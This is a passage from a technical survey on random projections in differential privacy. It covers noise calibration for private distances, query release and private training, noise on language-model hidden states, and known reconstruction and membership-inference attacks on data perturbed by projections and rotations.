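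They set the noise using a bound on the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, and include the probability that the bound fails in δ. The bound covers every record at once, so the guarantee also holds for records designed after the matrix is public. But the bound is loose in their setting, because they map each record to more dimensions than it had. For ten attributes and k = 1,000, a matrix scaled to preserve lengths typically stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 1.1, while their bound is 3.4. They also divide the projected data by k and point out that the noise shrinks as k grows, but the data shrink too, so this scaling doesn't make the result more accurate.

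The same caution applies to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), which adds noise to projections of a language model's internal states. There, two texts are neighbours if they differ in one token (a word or part of a word). A random projection onto k of d dimensions reduces the sensitivity to about √(k/d) of its original value, or 22% for our numbers. It also shortens a typical state by the same factor, so the gain comes from adding noise to k numbers instead of d.

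### More accurate private distances

*Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (Li and Li, 2023) improves the mechanism of Kenthapadi and colleagues in two ways. First, it replaces the formula for σ with the exact condition for Gaussian noise, which lowers σ from 4.86 to 3.73 in the example and the standard deviation for close pairs from 670 to about 394. Second, it replaces the normal entries of the matrix with random signs. With 2,048 attributes and k = 100, the longest row of a normal matrix typically has length 1.25, and the extra noise this requires makes the standard deviation about 55% larger than with signs. Projection with a secret sign matrix can reveal a single person's data, but here the matrix is public and the noise provides all the privacy, so signs are the better choice.

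Their fastest variant shuffles the attributes, divides them into k groups of equal size, gives each attribute a random sign, and adds up the signed values in each group. Each attribute then affects only one published number, so the sensitivity is still 1. Computing the projection takes one pass over the record instead of k.

Li and Li also compare projection with adding noise directly to the original record. Both need the same σ, because the sensitivity is 1 either way. When the noise is large, the variance of an estimated inner product is about d/k times smaller with projection, or about 20 times smaller for 2,048 attributes and k = 100. Adding noise directly gives the lower variance only when the noise is very small, which for 1,000 attributes requires an ε above 100. In their search and classification experiments, the projected methods needed an ε of about 20 to work well, which is a very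 weak privacy guarantee.

One way to reach smaller values of ε is to publish only the sign of each projected number and flip some of the signs at random. A small change to the record leaves most signs unchanged, because a sign can flip only if its projected number was close to zero. The basic version of the method assumes a minimum length for every record, because one attribute can change more signs in a short record than in a long one. A refined version did better than the noisy projections for ε between about 5 and 10.

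Li and Li's best results, with ε below 0.5, use a weaker definition called individual differential privacy. It compares only the owner's actual data set with its neighbours, not every possible pair of neighbouring data sets. They say this is not differential privacy, partly because the amount of noise may depend on the data and so can reveal something about it.

*Improved Differentially Private Euclidean Distance Approximation* uses Kane and Nelson's sparse matrix, in which each attribute affects only s of the k published numbers, each time with weight +1/√s or −1/√s. Every row then has length exactly 1, so the data owner doesn't need to check the matrix. The absolute values in each row sum to √s, which makes Laplace noise practical. This noise gives a guarantee with δ = 0, and the paper shows that it is also more accurate than Gaussian noise when δ is below roughly e^(−s).

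For s = 5, k = 100 and ε = 1, Laplace noise gives close pairs a standard deviation of about 374. Gaussian noise gives 394 and also needs a δ of 10⁻⁵. (The analyst must subtract 4ks/ε² from the squared distance between the published rows, or 2,000 here. The paper's main theorem prints half of that, but its general formula gives the correct amount.)

Some error remains whatever noise is used. The same paper cites a result by McGregor and colleagues about two parties who each hold a record of d yes-or-no entries and want to estimate how many entries differ. The error of any differentially private protocol grows at least as fast as √d, up to logarithmic factors. Randomised response has an error of this size, so a projection can do substantially better only for pairs of records that are close together.

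*A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications* (2026) applies the same design to estimating how many pairs of rows match in a join of two private database tables. This number is an inner product of two lists of counts. The paper projects both lists with the same sparse public matrix and adds independent noise to each. The error bound has the same three parts as the variance formula of Kenthapadi and colleagues, and the part that multiplies the projected data by the noise can dominate.

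*Private Sparse Sketches for Linear Regression* (2025) covers a mixing projection with a public matrix, where all the privacy again has to come from noise. The paper proves a lower bound using the limit that differential privacy sets on any test to distinguish two data sets. The bound shows that, for the paper's ordinary least-squares regression method, no other noise distribution would reduce the necessary noise by more than a constant factor.

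## How projection reduces the noise that privacy requires

Noise makes the distances between individual projected records inaccurate, but when a result combines many people's data, projection can reduce the noise that privacy requires in two ways. First, a result with fewer numbers needs less noise in total, so it can be more accurate at the same ε and δ. Second, a random subspace contains only a small part of any change fixed before the subspace is drawn, so the same noise can give a smaller ε.

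### Total noise and the way back

Suppose a result x consists of d = 10,000 numbers, and its sensitivity requires adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each. The noise has a length of about σ√d = 100σ. If the data owner first projects x to k = 100 numbers, the length of the noise falls to about σ√k = 10σ. The sensitivity stays about the same, because the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma or clipping limits it as in the last section. The projected result also keeps roughly the length of x, so the ratio of the result's length to the noise's length improves about tenfold.

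An analyst who needs the original 10,000 numbers has to estimate them from the k projected ones, and the obvious method loses all of the noise reduction. Let P be a d × k matrix of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The projection is Pᵀx, and multiplying it by P gives x on average. But this multiplication also stretches the noise by a factor of about √(d/k), so its length is 100σ again. The projection also adds its own error, with a length of about ‖x‖√(d/k), which is ten times the length of x, so adding noise directly to x would have been better.

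Projection therefore improves accuracy only if the analyst can use the k numbers directly or knows something else about x that helps reconstruct it.

### Private answers to many queries

Nikolov (2022), in *Private Query Release via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, uses such extra knowledge. A statistical query asks for an average over the data set, such as the fraction of patients who smoke and have diabetes. Let d be the number of queries, each based on a function with values between −1 and 1, and let k be the number of values after projection. (Nikolov writes k and ℓ for these.) The mechanism has three steps:

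1. Draw a random k × d matrix T, with normal entries or random signs, scaled so that it preserves squared lengths on average.
2. Multiply the vector of true answers by T and add noise to the k results.
3. Among all the answer vectors that a data set could produce, output the one whose projection is closest to the noisy result.

Step 3 works because the possible answers are limited. Each of the N possible records gives a vector of d answers, and the answers for any data set are an average of those vectors. The possible answers therefore form a convex set with at most N corners, which is small compared with the whole d-dimensional space when N is moderate.

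The accuracy proof bounds the distance between the output Ŷ and the true answers Q. Moving a noisy point to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any point in the set, so the distance between the projections of Ŷ and Q is at most the length of the noise. T roughly preserves distances within the set, so Ŷ and Q themselves are about as far apart as their projections.

The lemma for a fixed vector is not enough because Ŷ depends on T. Nikolov instead uses a 2017 result by Liaw, Mehrabian, Plan and Vershynin, which covers all distances within the set at once and allows an additive error.

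Write α for the root-mean-square error per query. A projected size k of about ln N/α² keeps the error from the projection below α, and noise on k numbers then determines how many people the data set must contain. Leaving out constant factors, an error of α with δ = 0 requires

min{ d/(εα), √(d ln N)/(εα), ln N/(εα²) }

people. The first two terms come from adding noise without projecting. The third is Nikolov's main contribution, and it doesn't depend on the number of queries.

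With a million queries about 20 yes-or-no attributes (so N is about a million), ε = 1 and α = 0.05, the three terms are 20 million, 74,000 and 5,500 people. An earlier method, SmallDB, needs about 111,000 people and must search through N^(1/α²) candidates, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The new mechanism runs in time polynomial in d, N, the number of people and 1/ε. For random queries, it needs at most a constant factor more people than the best mechanism with δ = 0.

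This result uses the lemma only to show accuracy. The noise in step 2 comes from a refined version of Moritz Hardt and Kunal Talwar's K-norm mechanism, which adds more noise in the directions where one person can change the answers more. Nikolov fits the mechanism to the answers that are possible after projection with the actual T, so the privacy guarantee holds for every T, including one that distorts distances badly. Step 3 is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

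Projection is not always necessary for this result. If δ may be positive, the data owner can add Gaussian noise to all d answers and move the result to the nearest possible answer vector. This needs about √(ln N · ln(1/δ))/(εα²) people, which is already optimal for the hardest queries, so all of the gain comes from knowing which answers are possible. Nikolov leaves open whether the same method works with δ = 0.

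The mechanism also estimates covariance matrices. For records of length at most 1 with 1,000 attributes, ε = 1 and a total error of 0.1, the bound on the number of people needed is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier bound was about 3.2 million.

### Synthetic data from a few dimensions

*RON-Gauss* (Chanyaswad, Liu and Mittal, 2019) avoids mapping the data back to the original space by releasing synthetic records in the projected space. It projects each record onto k random perpendicular directions, then estimates the mean and covariance of the projected data, adding Laplace noise to both. It draws the synthetic records from the normal distribution with these noisy estimates as its mean and covariance.

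A normal distribution can describe the projected table well, even though it would describe most original tables badly. Under mild conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are nearly normal, which is called the Diaconis-Freedman-Meckes effect. The number of projected dimensions must stay below 2 log m/log log m, where m is the number of attributes in the original table. For m = 100, Chanyaswad and colleagues calculate a limit of 13, but they appear to use base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms give a limit of 6.

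Using so few dimensions also reduces the noise. A covariance matrix for 100 attributes has 5,050 distinct entries, while one for 6 dimensions has 21, so far fewer entries need noise. The noise on each entry is also much smaller, because Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes that one record can cause across all the entries. If records have length at most 1, that sum can reach k, the number of dimensions, which is 6 here instead of 100.

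Projecting onto perpendicular directions of length 1 never lengthens a record, so this limit on sensitivity holds for every such projection and doesn't need the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The Laplace noise provides the privacy guarantee, with δ = 0. In tests of clustering, classification and regression on three data sets, the method was up to ten times as accurate as four earlier ones. The synthetic records contain no information about the directions that the projection left out.

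### Training on projected gradients

The standard method for training neural networks privately is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step it computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch, shortens any longer than C to length C, averages them and adds Gaussian noise. Storing a gradient for every example takes a lot of memory. DP-Adam adds the same noise in Adam, a popular optimiser that stores running averages of the gradient and its square.

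Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*, project the gradients before adding noise. Their method, DP-GRAPE, works as follows for a weight matrix with m rows:

1. Multiply each example's gradient by a random k × m Gaussian matrix, which leaves k rows.
2. Shorten each example's projected gradient to length at most C, average over the batch, and add normal noise.
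3. Update Adam's running averages in the projected space, then multiply by the transpose of the random matrix to get the change in the weights.

For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix and k = 16, each example's gradient shrinks from about a million numbers to 16,384. The computer can regenerate the random matrix from a short seed instead of storing it.

The privacy proof assumes that the attacker knows every random matrix. As in the federated learning example, clipping limits the sensitivity, here to 2C/B for a batch of B examples, and the noise covers a change of that size. Step 3 is then post-processing, unlike the similar step in Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's argument about LoRA.

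Random projection affects only accuracy here, and the theory shows no gain. For a smooth loss, Mulrooney and colleagues bound the average squared length of the gradient at the end of training by roughly √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε), where d is the total number of weights and n the number of training examples. DP-SGD has the same bound, up to logarithmic factors. The projected size k affects the bound only logarithmically, although a larger k reduces the number of steps. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which multiplying by P brings the noise back to a length of σ√d.

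The experiments mostly confirm this. Mulrooney and colleagues trained image classifiers with 85 million weights from scratch and averaged their accuracy over four values of ε from 1 to 8. DP-GRAPE was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than DP-Adam on MNIST (handwritten digits), but 2.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 0.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). When adapting the language model RoBERTa-Large with a batch of 40, DP-GRAPE used 24.4 GB of memory, compared with 78.1 GB for DP-Adam, and was on average one point more accurate across six tasks. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, DP-Adam ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor and DP-GRAPE did not.

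Accuracy on the RoBERTa tasks fell considerably when k was large. Mulrooney and colleagues suggest this is because the total noise grows with k and interacts badly with the randomness of the projection. They recommend keeping k below about 16 when adapting existing models.

They also tested the opposite order, with noise first and projection second. This version projects onto the strongest directions of the noisy gradient, which a singular value decomposition finds. Its accuracy was 12.1 points below DP-Adam on MNIST and 7.8 points below on CIFAR-10. Clipping and noise had made all directions almost equally strong, so there was little structure left to find. (In the image experiments, the search for good clipping thresholds and learning rates used the same training data as the final runs, and the reported ε covers only the final runs.)

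### A random subspace hides most of a fixed change

In DP-GRAPE, clipping limits the sensitivity, and the projection doesn't change it. Hu and colleagues instead use the projection to prove a smaller ε for the same noise. Projecting a matrix V to MV without noise gives no privacy guarantee, so they add noise before projecting and publish M(V + Ξ), where Ξ is a matrix of independent normal random variables with standard deviation σ, and M = ZZᵀ for a random d × k Gaussian matrix Z.

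An analysis that treats the multiplication by M as post-processing gives the guarantee of the ordinary Gaussian mechanism. In that analysis, the noise has to hide the whole difference Δ = V − V′ for neighbouring data sets that give V and V′. But M has rank k, so the output depends only on the part of V + Ξ that lies in a k-dimensional subspace. M removes the rest of Δ, so an observer learns nothing about it.

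Suppose first that Δ has a single column. The fraction of its squared length that lies in the random subspace is distributed like the sum of the first k of d squared independent standard normal variables, divided by the sum of all d. This is the Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2, which has mean k/d. If the subspace contains 1% of the squared length, the noise only has to hide a change one tenth as long as Δ.

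The share varies from one draw of M to the next, so Theorem 5 of Hu and colleagues sets a limit α and calls M good if the captured share is at most α. For good draws the proof uses the Gaussian mechanism with the reduced change, and it adds the probability of a bad draw to δ:

δ ≤ T(ε; α‖Δ‖²/σ²) + s · Pr[B > α].

T(ε; μ) is the probability that a normal number with mean μ/2 and variance μ lies outside the range from −ε to ε. B has the Beta distribution above, ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ, and s is the smaller of the numbers of rows and columns of V. The factor s appears because Δ may have several columns, so the proof splits it into at most s perpendicular directions. If the subspace captures at most a fraction α of each, it captures at most a fraction α of the whole.

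For d = 2,048, ten columns, and a change of length 1, the theorem allows the following noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with one tenth of δ reserved for bad draws.

| Rank k | Average share captured | Limit α on the share | Noise σ that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.79 |
| 32 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.94 |
| 128 | 6.3% | 10.9% | 1.48 |
| 512 | 25% | 32% | 2.54 |
| no projection | 100% | 100% | 4.44 |

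Here the privacy guarantee itself relies on the projection, through a fact about random subspaces closely related to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but it still requires noise.

The subspace has to be random, but the proof doesn't require it to be secret. The proof establishes the bound for each fixed M before averaging over the draws, so the guarantee still holds if the data owner publishes M. Like the single-pair bound in the last section, the guarantee covers only neighbouring data sets that don't depend on M, so a training method that uses the theorem has to draw a new M at every step.

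A smaller σ doesn't make each step more accurate. M equals the identity on average, so it has to magnify whatever it keeps, including noise, by about d/k. At k = 32, noise with σ = 0.94 ends up about 1.7 times as long as noise with σ = 4.44 would be without projection.

### The comparison with DP-SGD

Hu and colleagues tested M(V + Ξ) by training a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. A network pretrained on public images converted each image into 2,048 features, and only the classifier was trained on the private data. They drew a new M at each step. They compared the method with DP-SGD and with a private version of LoRA that adds noise after projecting, using δ = 10⁻⁴ for all three.

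At small ε, the new method was more accurate than DP-SGD. The private LoRA also beat DP-SGD, but only at even smaller ε. As ε grew, DP-SGD matched or slightly beat the new method. Hu and colleagues explain that all methods need little noise at large ε, so restricting updates to low rank hurts accuracy more than the reduction in noise helps it.

They attribute the advantage at small ε to the projection, which lowers the noise needed for a given ε. The calculation at k = 32 suggests that this can't be the whole reason, since the magnified noise vector is longer than DP-SGD's. They also found that their method beat private LoRA, especially at small ranks, although the two add noise of similar size. In that comparison, they use the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to relate the two methods' clipping thresholds. They leave open why some random projections give better accuracy than others.

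Each training step has its own failure probability, and these add up over a run. With batches of 1,024 from 50,000 images and up to 50 passes through the data, a run takes up to about 2,400 steps. Hu and colleagues say they set the failure probability to a tenth of δ. This must be the total for the run, because a tenth of δ at every step would add up to more than 200δ. With that total, the limit on the captured share at k = 32 is about 5%, compared with 4.4% for a single release.

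They also ran membership inference attacks on networks trained with M(V + Ξ). At one noise level, the attack's AUC rose from 0.56 at rank 16 to 0.86 at rank 512. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a model trained with the record above one trained without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The direction of the rise in AUC is consistent with the theorem, but test accuracy also rose, from 33% to 51%, so the attacks at low rank may have been weaker partly because the models had learned less.

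### Noise after projection at large rank

For larger ranks, Hu and colleagues study MV + Ξ, where the noise is added after the projection, and their proof does use the secrecy of M. Suppose one column of V changes and the observer knows all the others. The published versions of those other columns reveal roughly how M acts on every linear combination of them. The proof therefore splits the changed column into a linear combination of the other columns and a part perpendicular to them.

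The noise has to hide the change in the first part, and a bound on how far M stretches a fixed vector limits the sensitivity. For the perpendicular part, M is still random to the observer, so the noise-free guarantee for a single vector applies. The total ε for one column is the sum of the ε's for the two parts, and if several columns change, their ε's add up.

The theorem has strong assumptions. Every column must have length 1, and the perpendicular part must have the same length before and after the change. Both parts must also keep nearly the same direction. If several columns change, it must be possible to change them one at a time so that each step meets these conditions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be hard to verify or enforce in practice.

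The comparison with the Gaussian mechanism also makes the gain look larger than it is. The baseline assumes that M stretches the difference by the largest possible factor, which is about 5.8 for d = 2,000 and k = 1,000, but M typically stretches a difference fixed in advance by only about 1.7.

### Hidden states of language models

The factor √(k/d) also appears in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*. A hidden state is the list of d numbers that a language model computes from a text at one of its layers. Storing hidden states in effect stores the text, because different texts almost never give the same state. The paper's Proposition 1 fixes the k-dimensional subspace and instead assumes that the difference between two states points in a uniformly random direction. The captured share then has the same Beta distribution as before, and projection shrinks the difference to about √(k/d)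 of its length.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues holds for every pair of data sets because the mechanism supplies the randomness, whereas Proposition 1 assumes randomness in the texts. Across ten models with 124 million to 14.8 billion weights, the typical distance between the states of neighbouring texts shrank roughly as √(k/d) for k = 128, with an R² of 0.93. But the differences between states were far from uniformly random, and the paper treats this scaling mainly as an empirical pattern.

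The √(k/d) reduction in sensitivity mentioned in the last section therefore holds for typical pairs of texts but is not a worst-case bound, since a fixed subspace may contain the entire difference between a pair.

A projected state may also be useless to the model. The paper kept only the 128 directions to which the model's loss is most sensitive, and tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The predictions changed by a KL divergence of 5 to 10 nats, where zero means identical predictions. Removing those 128 directions and keeping the rest changed the predictions by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats.

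The paper then tested 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise to hidden states. None gave both moderate accuracy and moderate protection against an attacker who knows the noise distribution and tries to pick out the original text from a list. Some designs looked good against a weaker attacker who compares ordinary distances. On the model Mistral-7B, noise concentrated in selected directions reduced this attacker's success rate to 7%, while other designs with the same effect on predictions left it at 93% to 95%. An attacker who took the noise distribution into account succeeded every time.

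A theorem in the paper links the difficulty to the number of dimensions, d. It assumes that the noise in all d directions together may change the predictions by at most 𝒦 nats. It then considers every change to the state whose effect on the predictions, by a similar measure, is at most ρ. For at least one of these changes, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is at least ρ²d/(2𝒦). With d = 4,096, ρ = 1 and 𝒦 = 1, this is 2,048, so an observer could detect that change almost with certainty. Many of these changes are not produced by any pair of real texts, so the theorem does not by itself explain the 1,536 failures.

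The paper's solution is to train a model whose predictions depend only on a low-dimensional part of the state. The noise can then be large in the other dimensions without affecting the predictions much. In a model with 90 million weights, the best choice of noise directions was 20 to 33 times as effective as uniform noise, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 times in an ordinary model trained on the same budget. The new model was somewhat worse at predicting text.

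## What attackers recover from projections without noise

Differential privacy protects against an observer who already knows every record except one. Most attackers know much less, but they often want to recover a person's record, not just learn whether that person is in the table. What they can recover from a projection without noise depends on what they know about the matrix, the other records and the kind of data.

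### A public matrix and sparse records

Suppose a hospital publishes XP and P, and the observer doesn't know anyone's record. Liu and colleagues argued in their 2006 proposal that exact values stay hidden even then, because infinitely many records fit the published data. But many real records are sparse, meaning nearly all their entries are zero. A patient has a few of the thousands of possible diagnoses, and a shopper buys a few of a million products.

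Suppose each patient's results on four laboratory tests, A to D, are projected to two published numbers. The rows of P are (0.6, 1.1) for A, (−0.9, 0.4) for B, (1.3, −0.2) for C and (0.3, −1.5) for D. Alice's published row is (2.6, −0.4), which is exactly twice the row for C. If she has only one non-zero result, it must be a 2 on test C. Other records fit, such as 3.07 on A and 2.52 on D, but all of them have at least two non-zero results.

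The 2006 argument for privacy relied on the fact that any k rows of a random P are linearly independent with probability 1. The same fact makes sparse records identifiable. If two different records with at most k/2 non-zero entries each had the same projection, P would send their difference to zero. That difference has at most k non-zero entries, so this would contradict the independence of the rows. At most one record that sparse therefore fits the published row.

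Trying every combination of attributes to find that record would take too long. A faster way is to solve a standard linear programme that finds, among all records that fit, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example, the sum is 2 for the true record and 5.6 for the alternative. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed the theory behind this method, compressed sensing, at about the time of the 2006 proposal. Compressed sensing is meant for reconstructing signals such as medical images from few measurements, and random projections are its standard measurements.

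For a Gaussian matrix, a standard bound is that about 2s·ln(d/s) + 5s/4 published numbers are enough to recover a record with s non-zero entries out of d:

| Attributes (d) | Non-zero entries (s) | Published numbers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 50 | 434 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 197 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 243 |

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma helps explain why this works. A large enough random projection roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector, so two different sparse records have different projections. The property that makes the projection accurate therefore also exposes sparse records. As calculated in the first section, k = 3,684 keeps the distances among 1,000 points within about 11%. With 100,000 attributes, an attacker can also recover any record with up to about 280 non-zero entries from a projection of that size.

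A record that isn't sparse can still differ from a known one in only a few places. An observer who has last year's copy of Alice's record can project it with P and subtract the result from her new published row. This leaves the projection of the changes, which the same method recovers if there are few of them.

Yes-or-no records are vulnerable even when they are not sparse, because an attacker need only consider solutions made up of 0s and 1s. Kenthapadi and colleagues mention such data as a weakness of the 2006 method. A record with 2,048 yes-or-no attributes has 2^2048 possible values, while a projection to 100 numbers at ordinary computer precision holds about 5,000 bits, so normally only one record fits. But finding that record can be very hard if about half the answers are yes. Once k is more than about half of d, a linear programme usually finds it quickly, whatever the number of yes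 answers.

Mixing projections with a public S have the same problem, but the observer recovers columns instead of rows. Suppose 20 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and the hospital publishes 500 mixed rows. The disease column has 10,000 entries, of which 20 are non-zero, so by the bound 274 published rows are enough to recover it. The observer can identify all 20 patients without knowing anything about anyone beforehand.

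### A public matrix and data with a known distribution

An observer can also use general knowledge of the data. *Reconstructing Data Perturbed by Random Projections When the Mixing Matrix Is Known* (Sang, Shen and Tian, 2009) attacks the 2006 proposal this way. In that scheme several data owners share one secret matrix, so the organisation that receives the projected tables can learn the matrix if one owner colludes. The attack also assumes that the observer has enough records from the same population to estimate averages, spreads and correlations.

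If the attributes are independent and mostly close to their averages, Sang and colleagues subtract the averages, rescale the attributes and minimise the sum of absolute values as in compressed sensing. If the attributes are correlated and normally distributed, they compute the most likely record that fits. Write μ for the average record, Σ for the covariance matrix of the attributes and y for Alice's published row. The estimate is then

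x̂ = μ + (y − μP)(PᵀΣP)⁻¹PᵀΣ.

The formula starts from the average patient and uses the correlations to spread the difference between y and μP over the attributes. Stronger correlations make the estimate more accurate. If nearly all the variation lies in k directions or fewer, the estimate is nearly exact.

Sang and colleagues measured the recovery rate, which is the share of entries that the attack estimates to within a chosen relative error, such as 20%. They tested four small cases:

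- three synthetic sparse attributes projected to two numbers;
- three financial attributes from Japanese, Australian and German credit data, also projected to two;
- ten synthetic correlated attributes projected to four;
- three attributes of German loan applicants projected to two.

They plotted the recovery rates as curves, and in every case these rates were higher than those of an attack based on principal components. Sang, Shen and Tian (2012) again reported high recovery rates in simulations in *Effective reconstruction of data perturbed by random projections*.

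These cases are easier to attack than a projection from thousands of attributes. The loan applicants' attributes were the duration of the loan in months, the applicant's age and the number of existing credits. The number of credits has a standard deviation of only about 0.6, so an observer who replaces it with its average has two equations for two unknowns and gets good estimates of the other attributes. The observer could even recover all three exactly. Because the number of credits is a small whole number, the observer can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, solve for the other two attributes each time, and keep the solution in which both are whole numbers.

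### A secret matrix and some known records

If P is secret, the observer can learn about it from people whose original records and published rows are both known. As in the earlier example with 50 patients, d linearly independent records of this kind are enough to compute P exactly. The observer can then use sparsity or correlations in the data to reconstruct other people's records.

Such pairs may be easy to get. For example, a company might apply a secret rotation to its text embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers, before storing them with an outside provider. Anyone who can submit 768 suitable texts and see the stored vectors can compute the rotation and undo it for every other text.

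An attacker who knows fewer than d records can still recover part of the data, even if the projection matrix is a secret Gaussian matrix. According to *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods* (Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, 2008), if Alice's published row is a weighted sum of the published rows of people whose records the attacker knows, her record is the same weighted sum of their records. For instance, if her row is the average of Bob's and Carol's, so is her record. This inference is reliable as long as the attacker knows fewer than k records. With k known records, every possible published row is a weighted sum of theirs, so the attacker learns nothing from finding one.

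The observer can estimate any other record statistically. The published rows of Alice and the known people are jointly normal, with covariances given by the inner products of their original records. Each known record therefore gives an approximate linear equation for Alice's record. In Kun Liu's experiments, the most likely record became a more accurate estimate as the number of known records or k increased. Raising k to preserve distances better also makes this attack more accurate.

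### Maps that preserve distances exactly

Some proposals used a secret rotation instead of a projection to fewer numbers. A rotation keeps all d numbers per record and preserves every distance exactly, so clustering gives the same result as on the original data. In 2006, Liu and Kargupta, who had just proposed random projection for privacy, studied attacks on rotations with Chris Giannella in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*. They noted that an attacker who knows d linearly independent records and their images can undo the rotation completely.

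With fewer known records, an observer can choose at random among the rotations that fit them. The estimate of Alice's record is exact in the directions that the known records span, and the observer guesses only the perpendicular part. If that part has length h, the guess also has length h, so the error is at most 2h. For a record of length 10 with h = 0.3, the error is at most 6% of the record's length. Rotation preserves h, so the observer can compute it for each person from the rotated data and identify the most exposed people.

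That attack assumes the observer knows which published row belongs to which known record. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) drops this assumption. In its scenario, a few people in a medical or census table pool their own records but don't know which published rows are theirs, because the data owner has shuffled the table. They look for published rows with the same lengths, and the same distances between them, as their own records. If only one assignment of records to rows fits, it must be the right one.

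They tested the whole attack on two tables:

| | Letter Recognition data | Synthetic normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 18,668 | 100,000 |
| Attributes | 16 | 100 |
| Known records needed for an error of at most 15% | 4 | about 60 |

The matching step found every known record in the synthetic table and nearly every one in the real table. It took less than 450 seconds on a 2009 laptop, even with 100 known records. With four known records in the real table, the probability that the error was below 7% was still above 0.8.

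These success rates are for the most exposed record in each table, because the attackers choose their target after seeing the data. Among 18,668 people, someone's record is likely to be close to a combination of the four known ones. The typical person is much safer. Giannella and colleagues also corrected the 2006 paper's formula for the chance of success. The old formula is right only if the known records leave exactly two directions undetermined. If they leave more, it is too high for small errors.

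### Distances alone

A data owner might publish only a table of distances between people. Giannella and colleagues describe a 2008 attack by Turgay and colleagues on such tables. The attacker needs d + 1 known records in general position and their distances to the target, and uses them to locate the target's record, much as satellite navigation locates a receiver from its distances to satellites.

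Suppose there are two attributes, and the known records are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). Their squared distances to Alice's record (a, b) are 5, 13 and 2. Each distance gives an equation containing a² and b², and subtracting one equation from another cancels those terms. The first two give 16 − 8a = 13 − 5, so a = 1. The first and third give 9 − 6b = 2 − 5, so b = 2.

Distances from a random projection are less precise. At k = 100, squared distances are typically off by about 14%, so the same calculation gives only a rough location. Knowing more records doesn't remove this limit, because a published row holds only k numbers about a person with d attributes. The matching step is also harder, since lengths and distances no longer agree exactly with those in the original data.

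Kenthapadi and colleagues cite the work of Turgay and of Giannella as attacks on the 2006 method. Both attacks concern maps that preserve distances exactly, but the 2006 method shortens each record and preserves distances only approximately. The attacks that apply to it directly are those by Sang and colleagues and Liu's statistical estimate.

An attacker may not even need the exact distances. *Known sample attacks on relation preserving data transformations* covers releases that reveal only which of two distances is larger. If Alice is closer to Bob than to Carol, her record lies on Bob's side of the plane halfway between them. Ten known people form 45 pairs, and each pair gives one constraint. With 4 to 10 known records, the attack retrieved unknown records with a precision above 95%. Simple forms of added noise lowered the precision by only 10%, perhaps because a little noise leaves most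 comparisons unchanged.

### General knowledge of the data

An attacker who knows none of the people in the table may still have a sample of others from the same population, a case that Liu, Giannella and Kargupta also studied in their 2006 paper on rotations. A rotation turns the cloud of data points without changing its shape, so the attacker can match the direction in which the sample varies most to the direction in which the published data vary most, then do the same for the second direction, and so on. Each match could also point the opposite way, and the attacker uses a statistical test to choose the combination of signs that fits best.

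On 1,000 synthetic records with two attributes, the attack used a sample of 50 and recovered points that lay almost on top of the originals. In census data, with a sample 5% as large as the table, it came close to the true ages, years of education and working hours. The attack becomes harder with more attributes, because each one doubles the number of sign combinations, and it can easily confuse directions in which the data vary by nearly equal amounts.

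The 2008 survey states that this attack fails on projections with independent random entries because the published columns are then uncorrelated and equally spread. The columns have these properties on average over all such matrices. For a single matrix, they have them approximately if the data vary in many more than k directions, but not if a few directions dominate. Even where some structure survives, matching it does not restore the d − k dimensions that the projection removed.

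If the attributes are independent, an observer can also use independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones, without information about how they were mixed. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2006 proposal with four audio signals. The method recovered all four signals from four mixtures, though not their order or volume, and recovered none from two mixtures. They proved that no linear filter can separate any signal from k mixtures of at least 2k − 1 signals, and recommended projections that meet this condition.

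The proof covers only linear filters, so it does not apply to minimising a sum of absolute values. With sparse data, an observer can even learn about the secret matrix P. In the example with four laboratory tests, every patient with a non-zero result only on test C has a published row on the line through the origin and (1.3, −0.2). If many patients have a single non-zero result, a plot of the published rows shows four lines, one for each row of P. The observer can read off the directions of the rows, but not their lengths or which test each one belongs to. Sang and colleagues note that general knowledge of each attribute's average and spread helps to resolve these ambiguities.

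### Detecting one training example in a LoRA model

In the attacks so far, the attacker tries to reconstruct records. In a membership inference attack, the attacker wants only to know whether one particular record was used, and may know almost everything else. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of attack on models after full LoRA training without noise. They also proved that a single update of this training is not differentially private.

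They used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and a small image-recognition network. For each layer they drew a random matrix A once and multiplied every gradient by AᵀA/r, where r is the rank. This reproduces LoRA with A frozen. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first been trained to classify CIFAR-100 images.

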